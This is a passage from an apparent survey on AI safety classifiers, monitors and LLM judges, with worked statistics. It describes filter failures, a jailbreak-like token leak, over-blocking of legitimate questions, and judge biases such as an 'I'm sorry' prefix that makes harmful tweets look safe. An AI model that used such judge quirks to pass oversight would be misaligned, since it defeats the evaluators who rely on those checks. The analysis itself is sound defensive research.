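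Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, but no strategy that got the system to answer all eight questions, even at half the detail. The experience with the earlier cascade is a reason not to treat this as proof that no such strategy exists.

### Harmless examples that look harmful

A classifier can reach high accuracy in training by learning which words are common in attacks. To prevent this, developers pair each harmful example with a hard negative, a harmless example that closely resembles it. For the home-repair chatbot, the generator might pair "How do I get into my neighbour's house while she's away?" with "How do I let my neighbour into my house while I'm away?" The two questions use nearly the same words, so the classifier has to learn the difference in meaning.

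*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, applies this method on a large scale. Its classifiers protect AI agents from attacks such as planted instructions and attempts to steal data. The team described 160 kinds of risky request and had 74 open models write pairs for each. Other models checked the labels and discarded examples on which they disagreed. The team also removed near-duplicates within the harmful and harmless groups. It kept near-duplicates across the two groups because the classifier learns the most from these. After translation into 132 other languages, the training set had 935,405 requests.

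The team measured success by the F1 score,

F1 = 2 · P · S / (P + S),

where S is sensitivity and P is precision, the share of flags that are right. On the team's own test set, the largest model scored 97.0%, compared with 84.8% for the best of ten other guard models. On requests adapted from five public test sets, the scores were 91.3% and 84.7%.

The second pair of scores is less impressive than it looks, because about two thirds of those requests are harmful and a classifier that flagged everything would score 80.5%. The published precision and sensitivity imply that the largest SingGuard model flagged about 375 of the 1,120 harmless requests, or 33%, compared with only 4% on the team's own test set. Hard negatives thus taught the model to distinguish the kinds of pairs that its generators write, but much of this ability did not transfer to requests from other sources. The labels are also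 uncertain, because seven language models chose them by vote, and two of those models had also labelled the training data.

The system can either write out its reasoning, which takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds, or use small classifiers that read its internal activations, which takes about 50 milliseconds. The classifiers are almost as good at deciding whether a request is risky, but worse at identifying the kind of risk. Adding a classifier for a new risk doesn't require retraining the rest.

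### Small trained models against large prompted ones

A company may have rules that no general filter covers, such as a ban on revealing where its employees are. It could describe the rule to a large language model and have that model check every message, but this is slow and expensive. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, instead train a small model for each rule, using only generated examples. The tester supplies the rule and a few unlabelled samples, and the rest is automatic:

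1. A language model lists the ways in which cases can differ, and possible values for each.
2. The program picks a value and a label at random, and the model writes a case that fits the label but lies close to the boundary of the rule.
3. An "advocate" model argues that the label is right. Two judge models give their verdicts, and may change them after reading the arguments.
4. If both judges agree with the label, the case goes into the training set. If not, the generator rewrites it in response to their objections, or gives up after several attempts.

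Checking the labels was essential. In one comparison, accuracy on human-labelled cases was 85% with the debate and 58% without any check. When a single model criticised and revised its own cases, accuracy was 53%, little better than guessing between two labels.

The table compares two small models, each trained on 1,000 generated cases per rule, with two larger models given the rule in a prompt. The figures are accuracies on human-labelled test sets of 112 to 200 cases.

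| Rule | Trained GPT-4.1-nano | Trained Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Prompted GPT-5-mini | Prompted GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to repeated messages | 96% | 92% | 94% | 90% |
| Keep employees' locations private | 87% | 80% | 87% | 82% |
| Follow the instructions for a plan | 93% | 87% | 92% | 80% |
| Detect health advice | 89% | 79% | 73% | 85% |

Mazza and Levi overstate their results when they write that their small models consistently outperform the large ones. The trained GPT-4.1-nano leads GPT-5-mini by at most 2 points on three of the four rules, which is about three cases in the test on repeated messages. The trained Qwen model is behind GPT-5-mini on the same three. GPT-5-mini also wrote and judged the training cases, so the main achievement is that a much cheaper model can roughly match its teacher. Without the training, GPT-4.1-nano scored only 52% on two of the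 rules.

Testing only on generated cases would have made accuracy look higher. On health advice, the trained GPT-4.1-nano was right in 99% of generated test cases, whose labels a person had verified, but in only 89% of cases from an existing collection.

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), from JPMorgan Chase, tries to make generated examples resemble real messages more closely. Its method is structured like a GAN, but every part is a language model. A generator writes messages that break a rule. A discriminator compares one of these with a real message, guesses which is generated and explains its choice. An optimiser then rewrites the generator's prompt to remove the giveaways. The researchers kept the discriminator's prompt fixed because, when they let it change too, the discriminator started sorting messages into safe and harmful instead.

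The training set combined real harmless queries with generated harmful ones, so a classifier could learn to detect generated queries instead of harmful ones. Babu and colleagues produced the same kind of shortcut with heart scans. Lakara and colleagues tested only on real, human-labelled queries, which would expose a classifier that relied entirely on this shortcut.

On 581 queries to a financial search engine, the 1-billion-parameter model was 95% accurate at detecting attempts to manipulate the system. The much larger GPT-5.2, using a prompt written by another language model, reached 78%. Only 114 of the queries were harmful, so a filter that flagged nothing would have scored 80%. At detecting off-topic questions to a banking chatbot, the small model was 76% accurate and GPT-5.2 was 72% accurate, while flagging nothing would have scored 77%. The small model's macro F1, the average of the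 F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.66, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2. The small model therefore caught some of the off-topic questions, but it made about as many errors overall as having no filter would.

These experiments support training a small model when an operator has a specific rule and a lot of traffic. They do not show that small models beat large ones in general, because a better prompt might have closed some of the gaps. Lakara and colleagues suggest passing ambiguous cases to a larger model or a person.

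### Blocking too much

Claude Fable 5 drew complaints when Anthropic released it in June 2026, despite a low average refusal rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, the day after the announcement, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a less capable model. Within days, Fable 5 answered the question normally. Anthropic had set its filters strictly because Fable 5 without safeguards is as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public. Anthropic said it was working to reduce false alarms.

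Developers block some legitimate work deliberately. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards restrict many biological questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Over 30 days, the company found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity, including some by working scientists, and could not tell whether anyone intended harm. If investigators can't determine intent after studying the accounts, a classifier can't be expected to determine it from one exchange. Whether to block such exchanges is a policy question that more training data will not resolve.

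The average block rate over all traffic can also be far lower than the rate for the people most affected. Suppose 0.2% of exchanges are about biology and all the false alarms fall on them. A filter that blocks 0.05% of all traffic then blocks a quarter of the biology questions. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for questions about chemistry. The low base rate also limits how many flags can be correct. If one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter flags 0.05% of traffic, at most one flag in 50 can be correct.

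### Filters that did not run

A classifier also fails if the software around it does not act on its output. In one report from the 2025 bounty programme that looked like a universal jailbreak, the output classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag.

A larger failure came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from the contractors who evaluate its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside companies, many with weak screening, had vetted them.

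The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a record of the exchanges that the classifiers should have flagged. More sensitive classifiers would not have helped, and neither the attack tests nor the refusal rates could have revealed the gap, since both cover only traffic on which the classifiers run. A simple check would be to write a harmless test message that the classifier must flag, send it through every route to the model, and raise an alarm if no flag arrives.

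Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic staff had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that people then read the 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with possible peaceful and harmful uses. This result is reassuring but limited, because Sonnet 5 may have missed harmful transcripts and people read only a small part of what it flagged. Anthropic concluded that similar problems were now more likely to exist undetected, and raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

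## Language models as classifiers and judges

An operator can also give a large language model a set of rules and a message and ask whether the message breaks them. Several trained filters mostly matched or beat prompted models like this in their developers' tests. But a prompted model needs no labelled examples, and the operator can change the rules by editing the prompt. Testers use the same method to grade a chatbot's answers. Anthropic, for example, has its models grade Claude's answers in safety tests before a release, alongside human review.

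### From a written policy to a verdict

The prompt contains a policy and a case. For the home-repair chatbot, the policy might be "Flag requests for help getting into someone else's home. Do not flag people who are locked out of their own." The case might be "I'm watering my sister's plants while she's away, but I've lost her key. How do I open the back door?" Read literally, the policy requires flagging this request, which the operator probably doesn't want. Adding a few words about permission to the policy would fix this.

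The simplest output is a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The operator can also get a probability, because a language model computes a score for every possible next word. If z_u and z_s are its scores for "unsafe" and "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is

p = e^(z_u) / (e^(z_u) + e^(z_s)).

A language model can classify content by scoring "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the content violates a policy. Logits of 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no" give, after a softmax, an 82% probability of a violation. An operator who wants to miss very few violations can flag everything above 20%, and one who wants few false alarms can set the threshold at 90%. The model can also write out its reasoning before the verdict, which takes longer but lets the operator see how it interpreted the policy.

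Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, was an early language-model filter. Its prompt lists categories of forbidden content, and the model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category. Operators can replace the list with their own, although Meta trained the model on conversations labelled under the original list.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that apply any policy a developer supplies, such as a games forum's policy on posts about cheating. The models write out their reasoning before giving a judgement. Mozilla.ai's software for running them, described in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, uses the policy as the system prompt and adds a short instruction to end the reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. OpenAI developed the method with an internal model, Safety Reasoner, which it rewarded in training for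 reaching the same judgements as human experts. Models trained this way have practised applying policies, but not the particular policy a developer writes. OpenAI also offers ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts.

### Prompted and trained classifiers compared

*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) gives results on ToxicChat, a public collection of messages that people sent to a chatbot. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) gives results on the 2024 version of ToxicChat for small classifiers trained on labelled messages. These include the paper's own classifier, LEG, which also marks the words on which it bases its classification. The two sets of results allow a rough comparison, though the tests may differ in detail.

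| Model | Parameters | Basis for the verdict | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 120 billion | A short written policy | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | A short written policy | 79.9% |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large | 0.77 billion | Labelled examples from ToxicChat | 82.2% |
| LEG | 0.3 billion | Labelled examples from ToxicChat | 78.6% |
| LEG | 0.3 billion | Labelled examples from AEGIS2.0 | 70.0% |
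| LEG | 0.3 billion | Labelled examples from WildGuardMix | 61.7% |

A classifier less than a hundredth the size of the largest prompted model did about as well when trained on labelled examples from the right source, but its score fell by 9 to 17 points when the examples came from elsewhere. An operator with thousands of labelled messages from the service itself therefore has little reason to pay for a large model. Without such messages, a model prompted with a written policy will probably do better than a classifier trained on data from elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

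Applying several policies at once is harder. In one of OpenAI's tests, a case counted as correct only if the model reached the right verdict under every policy in the prompt. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did this in 46.3% of cases, the ordinary model it was built from in 32.5%, and Safety Reasoner in 52.2%. The measure is strict, since a model with 86% accuracy on each of five policies and independent errors would get all five right only about 47% of the time.

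Trained classifiers are much faster than models that write out their reasoning. LEG takes 8 to 15 milliseconds per message on a current data-centre chip, depending on its size, while Ant Group's SingGuard needed several seconds when it wrote out its reasoning. Reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some of its launches. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. OpenAI often launches a new product with a strict policy and relaxes it as it learns about the actual risks. This would be slow if every change required new data and retraining, as it does with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

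Prompted models are less consistent. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 of them judge the safety of the same material twice, with random word sampling turned off. Between 0% and 5.7% of the verdicts changed. One cause is that servers process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly alters the arithmetic and can tip a verdict when two options have nearly equal scores. The changes mostly cancelled out, so totals moved by less than one percentage point, but individual changes matter to a user whose message the filter blocks one day and passes the next.

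The written reasoning is useful for finding misunderstandings, but it is not a reliable record of how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that do not appear in the policy.

### Grading against a rubric

When a tester wants to know how good an answer is, a single verdict is too coarse. A rubric splits the judgement into criteria. Good criteria differ from question to question, and nobody can write them by hand for thousands of test questions, so testers often have a language model write the rubric too. For "How do I bleed a radiator?", it might produce these four:

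- The answer tells the user to turn off the heating and let it cool (4 points).
- It mentions holding a cloth under the valve (1 point).
- It explains that the valve should be closed once water flows steadily (3 points).
- It recommends checking the boiler pressure afterwards (2 points).

A judge then decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The score is

score = Σ w_i · m_i / Σ w_i,

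where w_i is the number of points for criterion i, and m_i is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer that covers the heating and the closing of the valve but nothing else gets 7 out of 10.

A mistake in the rubric is worse than a mistake in grading one answer, because it affects every answer in the same way. Suppose the model had wrongly written that the valve opens clockwise. Correct answers would lose points, wrong ones would gain them, and grading everything again would give the same result. But a person can check the four criteria in a minute, and the rubric can then be used to grade any number of answers.

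A judge may apply even a sound rubric differently from a person. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) assembled 5,003 text-criterion pairs from seven public collections with human ratings. They kept the original checklists for the yes/no criteria, wrote their own versions of the multi-level rubrics, and gave every judge the same wording. Three of the judges were inexpensive language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On yes/no criteria, such as those in a checklist for chemistry answers, these three agreed with the human label 70% to 80% of the time.

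The three judges did much worse on essays by language learners, which human raters had scored on a scale with several levels. Luna matched the human label on 14% of the ratings, DeepSeek on 15% and Gemini on 30%, compared with 51% for a typical human rater. The judges were too strict. Each put less than 5% of its ratings at the top two levels, while the human raters put more than a third there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how much to forgive a learner's small mistakes, but they inferred this from the errors and have not tested it. On another collection, a program that gave every answer the same level would have been right 60% of the time, more often than any of the three judges. A numerical rubric score can therefore look precise but contain little information.

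The study also tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which write no text. They read the case and the whole rubric in one pass and return a probability for each permitted answer. Jev processed all the material in 29 seconds for about 6 cents. The three language models cost 29 to 325 times as much and took between 14 and 105 minutes, partly because they handled each criterion separately. Across 27 accuracy comparisons with these models, Jev was significantly better in 4 and significantly worse in 4, so the language models seem to offer very little for their extra cost in routine grading.

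### A chatbot that rates its own conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic described a system called self-assessment, in which Claude judges its own conversations. After each answer, a hidden instruction has the model assess whether the conversation involved potentially harmful activity. The result can include a reason, a category of harm, a priority, and whether Claude refused the request. Business Today reports that the system has been running since June on a large part of Claude's traffic, and on every model released since Fable 5. It marks conversations for later review but does not block them, and Anthropic keeps its real-time filters for blocking.

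The check's main advantage is that it requires little extra computation. Claude has already processed the conversation to answer it, so the check adds only about 10 tokens. According to Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, this raises computing costs by less than 2%, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's 2025 filters.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier considered harmful, and 94% of those with high priority. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. These are good figures, but harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful and the system flags 78 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. The share of correct flags is

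78 / (78 + 999) ≈ 7%.

Even if all 100 harmful conversations had high priority, only 94 of the 1,093 flags, or about 9%, would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.08%. Anthropic's search of its contractors' chats, which Constantin covered, likewise produced many flags, but people found no clear misuse in the transcripts they read.

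A system that blocked conversations at this rate would block far more innocent users than guilty ones. False alarms matter less in review after the fact, because harmful conversations tend to come from the same few accounts. If false alarms are spread evenly, a customer with 1,000 harmless conversations gets about 10 flags, so several hundred flags on that many conversations would stand out. Prothom Alo reports that in August 2026 the system flagged more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse involving a single customer, and that Anthropic informed the authorities.

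The 78% is also limited because it measures agreement with another model, not with the truth. Suppose the expensive classifier finds 80 of 100 harmful conversations, and self-assessment flags 78% of those, or about 62. If self-assessment also misses the 20 that the expensive classifier missed, its true sensitivity is 62%, but the published comparison would not show this. Similarly, if both wrongly flag the same harmless conversation, this counts as a success in the comparison.

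Anthropic also tested the method on threats absent from its training. The researchers removed all examples of certain kinds of fraud and cyberattack from the training data, and the system still caught 90% of such cases. This is encouraging, but Claude will have read a lot about fraud and hacking elsewhere, so a new kind of misuse could be harder to catch.

### What sways a judge

Researchers have known about systematic errors in model judges since 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. They found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but that model judges tended to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers, and their own answers.

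The most recent large study of the first two tendencies is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, who collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models. The judges compared pairs of answers, A and B. To measure the effect of order, the researchers showed each pair both ways round and calculated

position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|.

A judge that ignores the order of the two answers scores 0, because each answer comes first once. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004. At the high end, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, meaning one of the two positions won 69% of the time. Newer models generally did better, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, still scored 0.083. Order affected many judges more on harder questions. When the order changed, the typical judge changed its verdict in 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer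 is objectively correct.

Qwen 3 8B was also among the most consistent judges in the study. Its verdicts hardly changed when the researchers repeated comparisons, because it kept favouring the answer in the same position. Repeating a test therefore cannot detect this kind of error. A judge's performance on one kind of material is also not a good guide to its performance on another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B was fifth-best on MT-Bench but second-worst on JudgeBench.

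The effect of answer length nearly disappeared in the study by Norman and colleagues. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less. This is surprisingly low, since even a fair judge should favour longer answers when those are better. They used a single set of instructions and turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so other set-ups may give different results.

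A cleaner test for such effects changes the wording but not the content. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did this with 4,606 chatbot answers to prompts about sensitive subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. They altered a copy of each answer, for instance by putting an apology in front of it, and asked the judge which version was safer, where the right verdict was always a tie. The table shows how much more often the altered copy won than lost, in percentage points, averaged over both orders of presentation.

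| Judge | Apology added | Invented source added | Same content in more words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −10 | −25 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | −4 | −14 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | −19 | +8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | −4 | −5 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −48 | +8 |

The apology had by far the largest effect. One of the altered answers begins with "I'm sorry" and a refusal, then supplies the requested tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. A person would find this as harmful as the same tweets without the apology. But safe answers very often begin with an apology, and most of the judges seem to have used it as a shortcut for identifying them. Command R made the opposite mistake and treated the apology as a sign of harm.

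The researchers also compared answers from two different chatbots, as a developer would. Adding an apology to everything one chatbot wrote changed its share of wins by up to 15 percentage points, and changing the order of the answers changed it by up to 29. Many published differences between chatbots are smaller than that. Longer wording changed the share by at most about 2 points here. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected by an apology, but a developer would need to repeat the test to find out.

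A judge can often agree with people and still have such problems. The 11 judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. The larger models agreed more often than the smaller ones but were not consistently harder to mislead. If most of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will get a high score. Some of the disagreement also comes from missing information, as in the essay grading. The annotators had training, examples and a detailed rubric, while the judges had only a prompt.

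### Judges with the same blind spots

A judge's errors are most misleading when they coincide with those of the model it is grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined what happens when the judge has no answer key and relies on its own answers. It then marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake:

measured accuracy = P(both right) + P(both wrong with the same answer).

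Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The judge accepts 55 of these answers and wrongly rejects the other 5. It also accepts 12 of the model's 40 wrong answers because they match its own. The judge therefore scores the model at 67% instead of 60%. In the study, every judge overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, and some judges gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company.

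*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how similar a judge's answers are to those of the models it grades. This similarity had an average correlation of 0.84 with the judge's scores. Better models may simply resemble good judges more, so the researchers also controlled for accuracy, and a significant link remained. The link was stronger for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites further evidence that judges favour familiar text and output from models that learned from them. GPT-5's lenient scores for three OpenAI models in the Petri trial fit this pattern. A developer that uses one of its own models to judge the others is likely to get somewhat inflated scores.

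Using a judge from another company only partly solves the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors on which Jev was most confident from each of seven collections, 84 in all, and checked how the three language models had judged the same cases. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about half would have repeated it, based on how often each judge gave that answer in comparable cases. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. These models come from five companies, and Jev and the Decider work quite differently from the other three.

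Some of these "errors" are debatable. In the collections with several raters per case, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors, so the judges may have chosen a defensible reading. But the judges also made the same mistakes as each other in cases where the raters were unanimous.

Having a second model check everything the first one flags can reduce the base-rate problem, but it helps less when the models share errors. In the earlier calculation, the first model produced 78 correct flags and 999 false alarms. A second model with the same rates and independent errors would keep 61 of the correct flags and 10 of the false alarms, so 86% of the remaining flags would be right. If the second model instead repeated half of the false alarms, it would keep about 500 of them, and only 11% of the remaining flags would be right. In Rao and Callison-Burch's simulations, passing Jev's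 uncertain cases to an inexpensive language model often cut the cost by more than half, but never raised accuracy more than 2.7 points above that of the best single judge.

### How well the remedies work

Testers can remove the effect of order by showing every pair twice, with the answers swapped, and counting a tie when the two verdicts conflict. An earlier study cited by Norman and colleagues found that this method raised a judge's consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. The method doubles the number of judgments, works only for comparisons, and does not correct other errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant still found a large effect of apologies after averaging over both orders.

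Narrower questions should also help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking whether an answer contains a specific kind of harm, such as misinformation, rather than asking which of two answers is safer, but they did not test this. Rao and Callison-Burch cite an earlier result in which checklists of yes/no questions improved agreement. But in their own experiment, giving a language model one criterion at a time instead of the whole rubric cost up to 80% more and changed none of their main conclusions.

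The evidence for letting the judge reason at length is weaker than its popularity suggests. When Rao and Callison-Burch set their three language models to high reasoning, Gemini's cost doubled, and the three repeated 97% of Jev's most confident errors, up from 96%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 95%. Reasoning may still help with complicated policies, where a model has to work through exceptions, but it apparently does not help when the judges all interpret a criterion the same way and the human raters disagree with them.

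A panel of judges, sometimes called a jury, decides by majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in

0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 ≈ 90%

of cases. If they all make the same errors, it stays at 80%. The experiments fall between these extremes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel from Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two had opposite reactions to the order of the answers. This panel was much harder to mislead than most single judges, though apologies and order still had some effect. The researchers had chosen its members using results from the same tests, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new material. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, no panel was significantly more accurate than its best member. Panels thus seem good at cancelling quirks that point in opposite directions,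 and of little use against errors that the members share.

A panel of language models can also do worse than a single model given well-designed questions. To train the part of LEG that marks suspicious words, Islam and Surdeanu needed labels for the words that made a message unsafe. They asked one small model, GPT-4o-mini, two leading questions about every message, why it is safe and why it is unsafe. They used the replies only if the model rejected the premise that contradicted the human label and accepted the one that matched it, and they kept only the words that the model listed both times. This produced word labels for 66% to 86% of the messages, depending on the collection. Islam and Surdeanu report that classifiers trained on these labels generalised better than those trained on labels from a panel. They also used the two questions to label the words in their test sets, which may have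 given their method an advantage. A human expert who marked the words in 150 of the test messages agreed only moderately with the model's labels, mostly because the expert marked whole phrases where the model had picked single words.

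## Classifying and detecting anomalies by likelihood

A prompted language model classifies an input by writing its answer. An older kind of generative classifier estimates how probable the input would be under each class, and picks the class that makes it most probable. This probability is the input's likelihood under the model. Likelihood can also be used to detect anomalies, because an input that is improbable under every class may be unlike anything in the training data. Classifying by likelihood works well but takes a lot of computation. Likelihood has failed badly at detecting anomalies in images, and researchers still disagree about why.

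### Bayes' rule

A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x, directly. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how each class produces its inputs, and p(y), how common each class is. It then combines them by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) · p(y′), summed over all classes y′.

Suppose a garden has two kinds of birds. The weights of each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 grams, around an average of 30 grams for the light kind and 60 grams for the heavy kind. At a weight of 50 grams, the height of the curve is 0.0242 for the heavy kind and 0.0054 for the light kind. If both kinds are equally common, the probability that a 50-gram bird is of the heavy kind is 0.0242 / (0.0242 + 0.0054), or 82%. If nine birds in ten are of the light kind, the probability falls to 33%.

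If the two kinds are equally common, a discriminative classifier can get the same 82% from a single curve, 1 / (1 + e^(13.5 − 0.3x)). Both classifiers label a 120-gram bird as heavy with near certainty. The discriminative classifier's curve contains no information about what birds usually weigh, but the generative classifier's bell curves show that 120 grams is six standard deviations above the heavier kind's average, so the bird is probably of neither kind.

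*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) traces the comparison of generative and discriminative classifiers back to 1975. The classic finding for simple models is that generative classifiers need fewer examples but make more errors once data is plentiful. In 2,835 training runs on text, Kasa and colleagues found that this pattern depends on model size. Generative models with 12 layers did better than discriminative ones when examples were scarce. One-layer models of all types were close to guessing with little data, and only the discriminative one kept improving as the data grew.

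### Classifying with a diffusion model

A diffusion model does not output p(x|y), but the error that its training minimises can stand in for it. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used this to turn existing image generators into classifiers without further training:

1. Pick a random noise level t and random noise ε, and add the noise to the image: x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε. The number ᾱ_t is close to 1 for little noise and close to 0 for a lot.
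2. For each label y, have the network predict the noise from x_t and y.
3. Repeat this N times and choose the label with the smallest average error:

   ŷ = argmin over y of (1/N) Σ ‖ε_i − ε_θ(x_tᵢ, y)‖².

The right label helps the network separate the noise from the picture. The researchers used the same noise for every label because the error varies widely between noise samples, while the difference in error between two labels is much steadier.

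With C classes and N noise samples, the method runs the network C · N times per image, while an ordinary classifier runs it once. For 37 breeds of cats and dogs and 250 noise samples, that is 9,250 runs. Li and colleagues tested each breed with 25 noise samples and continued with only the best five breeds, which cut the number of runs to 2,050 and the time to 18 seconds per image. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, one image still took about 1,000 seconds.

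A diffusion classifier trained on ImageNet reached 79.1% accuracy, within the range of the discriminative networks in the comparison (70.3% to 81.2%). On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, it scored 30.2%, while the best discriminative network scored 20.8%. But the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because an ordinary network got them wrong, which may have put similar networks at a disadvantage. On two other test sets with shifted distributions, the diffusion classifier did no better than its ImageNet accuracy would predict.

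### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it, such as water behind a seabird. A discriminative network can classify most of its training pictures by the background. Its loss on those pictures is then almost zero, so it learns little about the bird from further training. A generative model has to account for the whole picture, including the bird.

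In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this idea on five datasets. The hard test in the table covers the group on which a classifier does worst, data from a new source, or both. "Best rival" is the best of four discriminative methods, most of them designed to counter shortcuts.

| Task | Ordinary test: standard training | Ordinary test: generative | Hard test: standard training | Hard test: best rival | Hard test: generative |
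|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type (Waterbirds) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Cancer in tissue (Camelyon17) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on every hard test, but its lead varied widely. On Waterbirds it led by 46 points. On CelebA, an ordinary network came within half a point when both classes appeared equally often in training. On CivilComments, the generative classifier beat the best rival by 3 points on the hard test. However, it made more than twice as many errors as the standard network on the ordinary test, which would make it a worse choice for most moderators.

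The comments also allowed a test of the explanation. When the label was placed before the text, the network learned to write a comment given its label, and scored 61.4% on the hard test. When the label came after the text, the same network still learned to write comments, but it learned to predict the label from the text, and scored only 35.4%. A network trained only to predict the label scored 35.7%. Learning to generate text therefore helps only when the network learns to generate it given the label.

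A simulation tested this advantage on data with one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and 1,024 features of noise. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a bell curve to each class, made almost no use of the shortcut after 16 examples. Logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, relied on the shortcut until it had been trained on thousands. But when the reliable feature was four times as variable, the generative method did worse on both ordinary and hard tests. It gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, which helps only if those features are the reliable ones.

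*Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) repeated three of the image tests with a different diffusion model in two sizes. The diffusion model kept a large lead over standard training on the hard tests for CelebA (about 60% against 35%) and FMoW (28% against 14%). On Camelyon17 the two methods scored about the same, with 58.6% and 52.5% for the diffusion model and 58.1% and 53.8% for standard training. The discriminative networks were vision transformers, which need a lot of training data, so even the results on CelebA and FMoW may overstate the generative model's advantage.

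Sudakov and colleagues also built a generative classifier that predicts an image piece by piece. One run gives a likelihood for one label, and the classifier averages over 20 random orders of the pieces. It was up to 25 times as fast as a diffusion classifier and more accurate on ImageNet, at 81.3% compared with 77.2%. DINOv2, a strong discriminative model, scored 82.7%. On images from Camelyon17's new hospital, the smaller version reached 78.3%, the same as ordinary networks in the 2025 study.

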